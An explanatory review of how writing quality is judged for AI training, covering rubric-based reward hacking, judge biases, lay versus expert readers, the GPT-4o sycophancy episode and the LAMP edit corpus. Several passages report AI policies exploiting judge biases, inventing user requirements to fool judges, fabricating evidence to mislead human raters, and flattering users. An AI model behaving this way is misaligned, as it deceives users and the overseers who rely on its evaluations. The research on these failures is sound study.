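Applying a rubric correctly doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge to answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness, 1.10 in relevance and 2.91 in conciseness.

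The researchers point to the balance of criteria in the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted material carried only 8.6%. The data show only a correlation, but the explanation makes sense. It's much easier to list what an answer should mention than every way it could be bloated or misleading. The imbalance could be even worse for fiction, because a rubric can include a criterion that the story mentions a thermos, but it can't cover every way the thermos could be described badly.

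Judges can also have preferences that aren't in the rubric. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies how policies find such preferences by adding some deliberately. The researchers added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing or praise for itself. They also recorded the score without the bonus, so they could see when a policy began to exploit the bonus.

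Policies learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. They learned sooner when the feature was already about as common in good answers as in bad ones. Self-praise, which at first appeared more often in bad answers, took the longest. A judge's bias toward sensory detail or a resonant last line could therefore be among the first that a policy learns to exploit, since good stories often have those features too.

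The hacked policies also got worse at writing. On WritingBench, a general test, those trained to follow instructions scored 3.9 or 4.0, compared with 4.4 for a policy trained without a bonus. Some lost little or nothing on Arena-Hard, but Wang and colleagues suspect that its LLM judge rewards the same tricks.

Rubrics don't remove self-preference either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Gemma-4B overrated its own answers to health questions by nearly 11 points. The bias was comparatively low for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. A rubric for prose would need many criteria that are harder to verify.

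### How far better judges help

Weak LLM judges may cause many of these failures, and there is good evidence that stronger ones help. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as gpt-oss-120b did. Overall quality still fell with the stronger judge, but by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 on medical questions and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 on scientific ones. Even the best of the trained policies won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model when the panel judged without a rubric.

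Longer training may also reveal weaknesses in a judge that a shorter run would miss. Liu and colleagues' policies fooled gpt-oss-120b itself, but their gold-standard scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose quickly. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical results go up to step 450, although the two studies trained their policies differently, so their step counts aren't directly comparable.

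Panels of LLM judges, like panels of people, cancel out only the mistakes their members don't share. If the judges come from different companies, at most one is grading its own company's prose, so self-preference partly averages out, but a shared preference for machine prose would not. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, so judges from different companies may be less independent than they seem. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel matched medical and scientific experts about as well as such experts match each other, but that doesn't show it would match experts on fiction. The researchers used the panel only for evaluation, so no policy had been trained to exploit its mistakes.

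Pairwise comparison keeps a judge from inflating the scores of a whole group of drafts during training. Liu and colleagues had a judge compare every draft in a group with every other and rewarded each draft by its share of wins, so one draft's win was another's loss. Reasoning also raised the pairwise judge's agreement with the gold standard from 90.0% to 94.8%. But a policy trained with the non-reasoning judge still hacked it, and one trained with the reasoning judge learned to deceive other judges. Its answers added detailed requirements the user had never made, then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own requirements, which counted against the competing answer. The deceptive policy scored 90.8% on creative writing in Arena-Hard-V2, slightly more than the one trained with single scores. Training with the pairwise judge also took about six times as long.

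Developers can reduce some of these risks without a better judge. Yang and colleagues cut self-preference by 31.5% on average by having judges compare answers on one quality at a time. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) proposes screening judges for flaws that a policy would exploit, before training begins. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a method that uses exact checks where possible and shows the judge only what it needs for each criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes one method that repairs faulty rubrics before training and another that drops some criteria at random at each training step, so that the rubric keeps changing.

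Stopping training in time also helps. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric while it wrote, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same text without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns what the rubric rewards. Changes in the gap closely tracked the panel's rubric scores, and the gap was smallest within 100 steps of their peak. GPT-4o-mini's own scores, however, kept rising almost to the end of training. The gap can show that a policy has stopped getting better at meeting the rubric, but it can't reveal faults the rubric doesn't mention.

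## What happens when untrained readers grade writing

Developers who don't trust a language model's taste can have people grade writing instead, and the easiest people to recruit are chatbot users and workers on crowdsourcing sites. Chakrabarty and colleagues warn that feedback from "uncalibrated humans" can lead to reward hacking too. People can be uncalibrated because they judge writing by surface features such as length, confidence or ornament, or because they use the same score to mean different things.

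Mismatched numbers are easier to correct. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, combined five sets of ratings by 101 readers of short fiction. They rescaled each reader's scores to run from 0 to 1:

adjusted score = (score − reader's lowest score) / (reader's highest score − reader's lowest score).

Developers can compare scores from different readers by rescaling each reader's lowest score to 0 and highest to 1. If one reader's scores run from 4 to 8 and another's from 1 to 5, a 5 from the first becomes 0.25 and a 5 from the second becomes 1. The method fails when a reader has seen only bad stories, because the best of them still gets a 1. Developers can avoid the problem by asking readers which of two texts is better, since a comparison needs no scale.

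Neither method removes a bias toward surface features. If most readers favour ornate prose, their rescaled scores and comparisons will reflect that preference, and recruiting more readers makes it easier for a reward model to learn. Readers can also be biased toward text that is easy to read. In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (2025), participants found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of pairs. A rater who mistakes ease for quality would usually choose the AI text, whatever its faults.

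### How a surface preference becomes a habit

Human preference labels lean slightly toward answers with structure or jargon. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 human choices between chatbot answers. When only one answer had a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

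A reward model turns these percentages into scores. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a text that wins 65.5% of comparisons scores log(0.655 / 0.345), or 0.64, higher than the other text. The structured answers may have won for other reasons, such as better content, but a reward model can still learn to give higher scores for structure.

Training then magnifies the gap. If the starting model is equally likely to write structured and unstructured answers, and the drift penalty β is 0.1, the best policy would write structured answers about 600 times as often as unstructured ones. Even jargon, which people favored only slightly, would appear in about 85% of answers. Real training may stop well short of this, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

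Reward models can also favour features that people slightly dislike. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, vagueness or flattery, and compared reward models' choices with the majority vote of three people. The correlation between the exaggerated feature and the choice was −0.12 on average for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The people in this test hadn't labelled the training data, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of raters. Further training on examples that penalised the exaggerated features reduced the models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

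Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the redundant exposition, overwrought metaphors and florid descriptions in AI prose to a bias towards verbose answers in preference labels. They didn't test this explanation, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment that supports it. When researchers trained a model against a reward learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, it began to write longer, worse answers.

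Wen and colleagues tested whether training could make a model better at fooling people. They trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. Its reward came from a second model trained on users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Thirty-five people then judged whether answers from before and after training were right, with three minutes per question. They accepted the trained model's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, although its accuracy had barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both times, people accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and made more consistent arguments.

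These judges were experienced readers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Their main handicap was probably the time limit, and crowd workers often spend even less time on each answer. When the researchers trained the model with a reward for correct answers instead, it misled people far less often. They could make that comparison only because the questions had known answers. Stories have no answer key, so the same check could not show whether a policy had learned to write stories that only seem good to a hurried reader.

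### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting the flattery, but it didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

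Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company sided with the users and launched the update, then began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI now calls the launch the wrong decision. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

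In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more flattering answer only about half the time. But they were judging replies to someone else, while ChatGPT's users were rating replies to themselves. Someone rating a story written from their own idea may be as easy to flatter as ChatGPT's users were.

### Choosing between two poor drafts

Imagine that a user asks for the opening of a story about a woman closing her bakery, and a rater has to choose between these drafts:

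> The silence was deafening as Martha locked the bakery for the last time, a bittersweet symphony of endings and beginnings.

> Martha locked the bakery for the last time. She felt sad but also hopeful, because every ending is a new beginning.

An editor would reject both drafts. Picking the first trains the reward model to score a "bittersweet symphony" above a plain statement of feeling, and picking the second trains it to do the reverse. The label would look the same if the rater had chosen between two excellent openings, so it doesn't show whether either draft is good.

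Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that raters usually can't reject both drafts. Training on these forced choices will still move the policy in the right direction if raters reliably choose the less bad draft, so their claim that forcing a choice between two undesirable texts doesn't improve alignment is too strong. However, the two drafts may differ in dozens of ways, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered. When the drafts are equally poor, a slight preference for length or ornament can decide the choice. A model that makes the same mistakes in every draft will produce many such pairs.

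Letting raters reject both drafts, or score each one separately, would record how good the drafts are. But with scores, raters' scales would again be mismatched, and people may set different thresholds for rejection. Rating drafts separately doesn't remove surface bias either, since ChatGPT's users showed that bias when rating single replies.

### Lay and expert readers compared

Several recent tests have found that ordinary readers like AI writing at least as much as human writing. In 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence asked readers of his blog to rate eight stories of about 350 words without knowing who wrote them. They preferred the AI stories, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. The human stories came from four novelists who have together sold around 15 million books, by Lawrence's (2025) estimate. More than 86,000 readers took a *New York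 Times* quiz in 2026, and 54% preferred the AI passages. FlowingData (2026), a website about statistics and data visualisation, notes that short passages like those in the quiz don't require sustained coherence.

For *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg had 1,498 adults each read one story by either a person or ChatGPT. They told half the readers that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had. Readers rated the AI stories higher for quality and found them more absorbing, but they gave higher ratings when they thought the author was human. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that the AI stories' advantage was 6% for quality and 8% for engagement.

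*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether experts would agree with general readers by giving both groups the same texts. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and writers from leading MFA programmes wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, working from the same instructions and examples. Three MFA-trained readers and 19 college-educated general readers judged each of 150 pairs, choosing between a human excerpt and an AI one without knowing which was which.

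| | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers in the whole study | 28 | 516 |
| Odds ratio for AI, writing quality | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Approximate share choosing AI for quality | 27% | 57% |
| Odds ratio for AI, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Approximate share choosing AI for style | 29% | 51% |
| Agreement on quality (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |

An odds ratio below 1 favours the human text. The study divides the AI excerpt's odds of being chosen by the human excerpt's odds, which squares the ordinary odds and makes the preferences look more extreme than they were. A ratio of 0.13 means that experts still chose the AI excerpt about a quarter of the time.

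The general readers agreed with each other only slightly more often than they would by chance. But if kappa is treated as the average correlation between two judges, Amabile's panel formula gives 19 of them a reliability of 0.62, not far below the 0.68 for three experts. About 24 general readers would match the three experts, and they may not be cheaper. The researchers paid experts $7.50 per quality comparison and general readers about $15 an hour. At those rates, 24 general readers cost more than three experts if each reader needs more than 3 minutes 45 seconds to read up to 900 words and explain their choice in two or three sentences.

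A larger crowd would measure the crowd's preference more precisely, but in this study that preference was the opposite of the experts'. The more strongly a detector flagged an excerpt as AI, the less likely the experts were to choose it, while general readers didn't penalise such excerpts. The density of clichés explained part of the effect on experts. Both groups preferred excerpts from models fine-tuned on the authors' books, so the experts weren't simply loyal to human writers. But the 28 experts had also written the human excerpts, though none judged their own, and their similar training may have given them similar tastes.

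### Whose taste should count

Most fiction is meant for people without workshop training, so it seems odd to let workshop graduates decide whether it is good. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) recruited 131 lay judges as well as 28 experts because expert writers "aren't always the representative consumer base". Lay readers also have criteria of their own, rather than just failing to apply the experts'. Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each text, trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences, and grouped readers by the features that mattered most. Without any information about expertise, the method put most lay readers in one group and most experts in the other. Readability, vocabulary and sentence structure mattered more in the lay group, while variety of theme, rhythm and emotion mattered more in the expert group. The researchers conclude that a universal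 standard for good writing may be an oversimplification.

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, found that non-expert readers preferred AI poems to poems by famous poets. They suggest that the AI poems were simpler, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied with *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). The blog Marginal Revolution (2024) had already answered this kind of criticism, commenting that readers' poor taste doesn't much reduce the importance of the result. The blog is right if the aim is to predict what people will enjoy, but Davis's objection matters if the aim is to write better poems.

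But a quick choice between short passages may not predict which books people will enjoy or buy. Holloway, in *AI-Generated Stories Outperform Human Writing in Reader Ratings*, describes a study of more than 14,000 self-published titles in which those with signs of AI generation sold less. Publicity, covers or authors' reputations could account for that, so it's weak evidence about the prose. Lawrence expects human authors would clearly win with 20,000-word novellas, but couldn't find enough readers to test this.

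The best argument for using experts is that a reward affects far more than the text being rated. A reader may enjoy "a bittersweet symphony" once, but a policy that learns to write it will use it for thousands of readers, and all of them will soon find it a cliché. People who read a lot of prose, including bad prose, are more likely to notice the problem before training spreads it. That doesn't give them authority over what other people should enjoy, and they can mistake their profession's fashions for quality.

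Lay ratings therefore suit writing that has to work on a first reading, such as product descriptions, instructions and light entertainment. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a study of very short Spanish fiction, similarly suggests that non-experts can judge accessibility, engagement and emotional effect, while experts can judge narrative structure and stylistic innovation. The raters should come from the intended audience and read pieces of realistic length. Because tastes differ so much, a reward for a particular audience would be more useful than an average over everyone.

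Expert judgement is better suited to literary fiction, to tools that edit a writer's draft, and to any reward that a developer plans to optimise hard. Lay readers can then separately check whether people want to read the result. When experts and lay readers disagree, the developer should find out why before release, which OpenAI failed to do with GPT-4o.

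## How professional writers' edits are collected and what they contain

An editor who has to choose between the two openings of the bakery story can only pick the less bad one. If the editor can rewrite the first opening instead, they can cut the "deafening silence" and the "bittersweet symphony", leaving "Martha locked the bakery for the last time." The original and the edited version then differ only in the phrases the editor objected to, and the edited version is the one the editor prefers, since they made the cuts to improve the sentence.

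Chakrabarty and colleagues presented LAMP, a corpus of edited AI paragraphs, in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. It pairs AI drafts with their edited versions because two separate drafts can differ in setting, length, tone and plot as well as quality, while an edit keeps most of these fixed. In the researchers' example, a father and daughter visit a Japanese restaurant, and the AI draft mentions the hum of conversation and the clinking of chopsticks. The editor kept the restaurant and its chef, but replaced these sounds with "we have our father-daughter dinner" and added that the two had been coming since the mother died.

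The researchers say such pairs also improve agreement between judges, but they didn't test judges on pairs of unrelated drafts, so their agreement figure has no baseline.

### From published paragraphs to AI drafts

To get realistic writing tasks, the researchers started with published prose. They picked about 1,200 paragraphs that made sense on their own, had GPT-4o summarise each one as an open question, and discarded questions that were badly formed or too specific. Of the 1,057 questions that remained, 815 came from fiction in the *New Yorker*, 212 from travel, food and personal writing in the *New York Times*, and 30 from the advice column Dear Sugar.

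One of the personal essays describes a father's dating profile, with his "pandemic scruff, cheeky smirk and favorite frayed T-shirt". GPT-4o turned the essay into a question about how new photos and prompts had affected the father's success. The model that answered the question was not given these details, and its draft included the phrase "love, loss, and new beginnings in a way we never had before". Some of the vagueness that editors later complained about may therefore come from the short questions.

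GPT-4o wrote 393 of the drafts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 368 and Llama 3.1 70B 296. The instructions named the publication, asked for 10 to 15 sentences, and told the model to avoid clichés and ornamental language. The editors still found clichés in the drafts despite that instruction.

### Seven kinds of fault

Before collecting edits on a large scale, the researchers ran a smaller study to find out what writers object to in AI prose. Eight writers with MFA training edited 25 paragraphs each. They marked any span they wanted to change, rewrote it, and described the fault in their own words. This produced about 1,600 edits and 50 labels, many of which overlapped. For example, one writer used "Show don't tell" for what another called "Unnecessary because implied". Two of the researchers sorted the labels into groups and kept the seven groups to which at least four of the eight writers had contributed.

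| Fault | What is wrong | AI draft | Writer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | Ill-fitting words, unclear pronouns, too much passive voice | The sky "seemed to hover" | "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | Run-on sentences, missing transitions | "his words slurring together like a sloppy melody" | "His words started to slur, blurring one into the next." |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | Telling readers what they know or could infer | The expressway "loomed above, a concrete behemoth" | "cast a long shadow" |
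| Cliché | Phrases and images worn out by overuse | Being alone "settled over her like a heavy blanket" | "Her mother would never come back." |
| Lack of specificity and detail | Generalities where the reader needs something particular | "a series of whispered concerns among his colleagues" | "Pain was Dr. Arthur Steiger's forte." |
| Purple prose | Ornate language that draws attention to itself | "a residue of weary resilience and a few hopeful echoes" | "She cried without relief." |
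| Tense inconsistency | Unintended shifts between tenses | Snowflakes "began to drift" | "drifted" |

The labels are less precise than they look in a table. "Began to drift" and "drifted" are both in the past tense, so the writer's objection there wasn't to inconsistent tense. Chakrabarty and colleagues also discuss a line about a man who "tips generously but modestly, as if acknowledging a pact of respect". They list the fault as poor sentence structure, but the writer's version, "always leaving a 22% tip", mainly adds detail. Overlaps like this help explain why editors in the agreement test described earlier agreed much more often about where a fault was than about what to call it.

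### What the writers changed

Eighteen writers, three of them from the smaller study, then edited the full set over two and a half months. They were paid by the batch of 25 paragraphs, and each batch took about three hours, or seven minutes a paragraph. They could mark as many spans as they liked, but had to label each with one of the seven faults or "Other". They chose "Other" for only 10 of their 8,035 edits, which suggests the list covered what they wanted to fix, although the researchers had taught them the list beforehand.

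After editing a paragraph, the writer scored both the original and the edited version from 1 to 10. Writers may have scored the original lower because they had just spent seven minutes looking for faults in it.

The writers averaged between seven and eight edits per paragraph. Replacements made up 74% of the edits, deletions 18% and insertions 8%. The researchers counted an edit as an insertion if it removed nothing or made the text at least 40 characters longer, and as a deletion if it added nothing or made the text at least 40 characters shorter, so a replacement can be anything from a changed word to a new sentence of similar length. Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, exposition for 18%, clichés for 17% and the other three faults for the remaining 17%. An editor can fix most of these faults within a sentence or two. But a dull plot or a character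 who never changes wouldn't show up in a single paragraph, and editing one span couldn't repair it.

The researchers used a program to score how similar each edited passage was in meaning to the original. Excluding deletions, 70% of the edits preserved the meaning by their cut-off, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Some of the other edits changed a great deal. One writer replaced a sentence about the precise timing of Sophia's smoking breaks with a remark that old age lets people stop caring what others think. A judge who prefers the second version may simply find the new idea more interesting. So an edited passage and its original can differ in more than wording, though they will usually differ less than two unrelated drafts.

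The writers didn't know which model had written which paragraph, and they rated the three models almost equally. After an adjustment for each writer's personal scale, GPT-4o and Claude averaged 5.2 on non-fiction and Llama 5.0, which was not a statistically significant difference. All three averaged 4.5 on fiction. The writers also found similar proportions of each kind of fault in the three models' paragraphs, although GPT-4o produced somewhat more purple prose and Llama more needless exposition. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the AI paragraphs, and phrases such as "a mix of" and "the weight of" were far more common in them than in the published originals.

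Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the models share faults because their training data overlapped or the same people rated their outputs, but they didn't test either explanation. These shared faults mean that edits to one model's drafts should also help train a reward model to judge another's. It's less clear how far this applies to newer models, since all three models date from 2024 and later ones may have habits that these editors never saw.

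The later reward-model paper by Chakrabarty and colleagues uses a larger version of LAMP, with 1,282 pairs, 225 more than the earlier version. The 50 paragraphs that three writers each edited would account for 100 of the extra pairs.

### Putting the scores on one scale

To correct for the writers' different personal scales, the researchers converted each score to a z-score:

z = (score − writer's average score) / standard deviation of the writer's scores.

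Suppose a generous writer's scores average 7, a harsh writer's average 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The generous writer's 8 and the harsh writer's 3 both become a z-score of +1, which is one standard deviation above that writer's average. The researchers then rescaled the z-scores to run from 1 to 10. A z-score uses all of a writer's ratings, whereas rescaling between the writer's lowest and highest scores depends on only those two, which may be flukes.

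The conversion assumes that every writer received equally good paragraphs on average, which is reasonable here. If a writer edits 25 paragraphs drawn at random, luck will typically shift their average by about a fifth of a standard deviation (1/√25), far too little to explain medians as far apart as the 7 and 2 mentioned earlier. The conversion also assumes that all the writers are equally good judges. For researchers who doubt this, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of how people rate machine translations, describes an alternative that gives more weight to raters who identify more errors.

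Z-scores lose some information. The harsh writer may have believed that nearly all the drafts were bad, and the adjusted scores don't record this. They can also hide how much a writer thought the editing helped. Suppose one writer gives every draft a 5 and every edited version a 6, while another gives every draft a 2 and every edited version a 9. If each writer's z-scores are calculated from the draft and edited scores together, both writers' drafts become −1 and their edited versions become +1, even though the second writer saw a much larger improvement.

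An adjusted score is therefore relative to the other paragraphs in the same project. In one LAMP paragraph, the narrator sits in a car during a storm, and the rain is "drumming out a rhythm that seemed to match the beat of my heart". The editor cut that phrase and many others, and the adjusted score rose from 3.3 to 7.0. A 7.0 means that the editor thought the result was good compared with those other paragraphs, but a magazine might still reject it.

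### Testing whether edited text is better

The writers were paid to make changes, and they scored their own edited versions. The claim that those versions are better therefore relies on the editors' own judgment. The blind ranking test described earlier is a better check. Across 600 rankings, with 1 as the best rank, the writer-edited versions averaged 1.5, the AI-edited versions 2.0 and the unedited drafts 2.5.

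These averages imply that experts preferred the writer-edited paragraph to the original between 65% and 85% of the time. Each ranking compared the writer-edited version with two others, the original and the AI-edited version. Its average rank of 1.5 means it lost half a comparison per ranking on average, so it won 75% of its comparisons overall. It came first in 65% of rankings, so it beat each of the others at least 65% of the time. Its win rate against the original would be highest, at 85%, if it beat the AI-edited version only 65% of the time, since the two rates must average 75%. The label "edited is better" is therefore right much more often than not, but a reward model trained on it will learn from a fair number of pairs that another expert would have labelled the other way.

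To produce the AI-edited versions, each model edited its own paragraphs in two steps. It first looked for weak spans, guided by a few examples from the writers, and then rewrote each span using 25 examples of how writers had fixed that kind of fault. For half the sets, the researchers skipped the first step and gave the model spans that a writer had marked. The average rank was 1.99 either way, so finding the faults evidently wasn't what limited the models.

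The models were good at simplifying but bad at adding detail. Where a draft had "confusion clouded his understanding like the haze hanging over the park", a model wrote "he remained confused". But when a model tried to make a character more specific, it gave him eyes like "a deep well of anger and desperation". A writer edited a passage with a similar problem, in which a woman is kept awake by noise and her irritation turns into "a strange, disconnected calm". The writer added the woman's thought that at least somebody else was awake too. Edits that add this kind of detail are the best reason to pay writers, because a model that could already make them would have less need of a reward for doing so.

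The ranking test's one serious weakness is that the judges were 12 of the 18 editors. None of them ranked a paragraph they had seen before, but they had all learned the same seven faults and practised removing them, so they were likely to prefer a version in which a colleague had done the same. The test shows that the edits reflect a taste the group shares. It doesn't show whether people outside the group would prefer the edited versions, and the split that Chakrabarty and colleagues found between MFA-trained and general readers gives some reason to doubt that they would.

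### Whose taste the edits record

The researchers recruited the 18 editors, aged 26 to 35, through the mailing lists of MFA programmes in the United States. Ten had studied or were studying fiction and five poetry. Many also worked as editors, teachers or journalists. Five of the 18, all aged 28 to 31, edited 598 of the 1,057 paragraphs (57%), so LAMP largely reflects the judgment of five people.

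In their study of AI models that imitate famous authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that MFA-trained writers can stand in for expert writers in general, noting that 17 of the 20 young fiction writers whom the *New Yorker* singled out in 2010 had an MFA. This is fair evidence that the degree is common among successful American literary writers. But the same magazine supplied 77% of the paragraphs behind LAMP's instructions, so the argument and the dataset both rely heavily on its choices. A developer can't learn much from them about what a good editor of thrillers, or a good editor in Lagos or Delhi, would do.

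The list of faults also reflects a preference for spare prose. Cliché, purple prose and needless exposition are all faults of saying too much, and a writer from a more ornate tradition might defend some of what these editors cut. People writing for family and friends may not regard stock phrases as a fault. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), members of the public edited AI drafts of personal messages, and some added phrases such as "She will forever be a part of our lives".

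Other professional editors dislike some of the same habits as the MFA writers. *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,187 AI texts edited by a team with backgrounds in professional writing, editing and translation. These editors had no list of faults to choose from, and the texts included summaries and answers to factual questions as well as creative writing. The 14 editors who answered a survey complained of over-explanation, repetitive vocabulary and repetitive structure, along with factual errors and inconsistent formatting. The first three complaints would fit easily into LAMP's categories.

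The working conditions may also have affected the edits. Chakrabarty and colleagues warn that people paid to edit someone else's text may be less invested in it than in their own, and that the similarity of the drafts could have tired them. Several writers said that AI prose needed more editing than human prose, and the repetition made the editors feel robotic. Tired editors tend to fix the faults that are easiest to spot.

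### Traces of the model's style

Editors don't change what they don't notice. If a habit in the model's writing survives in most of the edited paragraphs, it will appear in both the better and the worse text of those pairs, so a reward model won't learn from them to penalise it.

Baumler and colleagues measured how much of a model's style survives editing. The 81 participants chose writing tasks in which they cared about sounding like themselves, such as wedding vows or an apology. Each participant wrote two texts alone and edited four drafts that an AI had written from details they supplied. The researchers then compared the texts using a program that represents writing style as numbers, which tend to be close together for texts by the same author.

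Editing moved the drafts towards each participant's own style by about half a standard deviation. But the edited texts remained much closer to AI writing than to what the same person had written alone, with a gap of 1.43 standard deviations. They also resembled other participants' edited texts more than their own author's unaided writing. The parts that people left alone were much the same for everyone, although each person's changes were individual. The participants didn't seem to notice, and rated their edited texts just as representative of their style as their unaided writing.

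LAMP's editors probably left fewer traces of AI writing. They were trained writers who had seen dozens of AI drafts and were trying to improve the prose, whereas the participants in the other study were trying to sound like themselves and could stop after two minutes. Some indirect evidence suggests that traces remained. In the reward-model paper, Chakrabarty and colleagues tested Pangram, a commercial AI detector, as a judge of quality, counting the text that looked less like AI as the better one. It picked a published author's paragraph over an AI imitation every time, but on pairs from LAMP's ranking test it picked the version experts preferred only 56.5% of the time. Two thirds of the LAMP pairs included a writer-edited version, which the experts usually preferred. If editing had made the paragraphs look human, the detector should have agreed with the experts much more often.

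By contrast, Artemova and colleagues found that experts' edits usually got AI text past detectors. They tested different detectors, and their editors changed about 70% of each text on average, although the guidelines recommended 20% to 40%. Removing a model's style may require heavy rewriting, but that doesn't necessarily make the text better. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), which followed people as they edited AI-written abstracts of computer science papers, reports that extensive changes were often ineffective.

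LAMP's pairs can therefore teach a reward model to tell an AI paragraph from an improved version of it, but they contain no prose that a good writer composed from scratch. Because of this limit, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 180 paragraphs of published human writing to the training data before scoring the work of award-winning authors.

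## How edits are turned into pairwise and scalar rewards

Each LAMP sample contains an edit, which implies that the new version is better, and the writer's scores for both versions. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a family of reward models, called Writing Quality Reward Models (WQRM), on both kinds of judgement.

For example, the score for the paragraph about the rainstorm rose from 3.3 to 7.0 after editing. The instruction was to describe what happened while the narrator sat in a car in La Conchita, waiting for a call in torrential rain. The editor cut the rhythm that matched the narrator's heartbeat, changed "darting" to "darted", and split up some long sentences.

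### Four training examples from one edit

The La Conchita sample becomes four training examples:

| Type | What the model reads | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Draft, then edited version | 2 |
| Pairwise | Edited version, then draft | 1 |
| Scalar | Draft | 3.3 |
| Scalar | Edited version | 7.0 |

If the edited version always came second, a model could learn to answer 2 without comparing the paragraphs. With both orders in the training data, always choosing the same position is right only half the time.

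Other researchers have found that including the second order helps. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to compare two chatbot answers and explain its choice. Leaving out the swapped copies lowered its score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, from 88.1 to 86.8. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried rewarding its judge only when it chose correctly in both orders. WQRM has no such rule, so its choice can still change when the order does.

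Chakrabarty and colleagues used 1,000 of LAMP's 1,282 samples for training, 67 for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and 215 for testing. The training samples give 2,000 pairwise examples and 2,000 scalar ones, so a model trained on both kinds gets 4,000. All 4,000 come from the same 1,000 edits, since swapping the order of two paragraphs adds no new judgement about them.

The examples leave out the writing instruction. This does little harm within LAMP, where both paragraphs answer the same instruction. But a well-written paragraph on a different subject could outscore the La Conchita one, so anyone using the reward to train a policy would need a separate check that the text does what the user asked.

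### The small version

The smaller WQRM models use ModernBERT-Large, an encoder, which is a language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its context. Chakrabarty and colleagues pool the vectors of all the tokens in a paragraph into a single paragraph vector. A final component, called a head, turns paragraph vectors into an answer.

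The head for scores multiplies each number in the paragraph vector by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a single number, z. A sigmoid then fits z to the range from 1 to 10. The natural way to do this is

score = 1 + 9 × sigmoid(z).

A z of 0 gives a score of 5.5. The model has to produce a z of about −1.07 to give the La Conchita draft its 3.3, and a z of about 0.69 to give the edited version its 7.0. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted score and the writer's. If the model starts by scoring both versions 5.5, the squared difference is 2.2², or 4.84, for the draft and 1.5², or 2.25, for the edited version.

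The head for comparisons has no weights of its own. It calculates the cosine similarity of the two paragraph vectors, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|).

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The penalty is cross-entropy, the −log of the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

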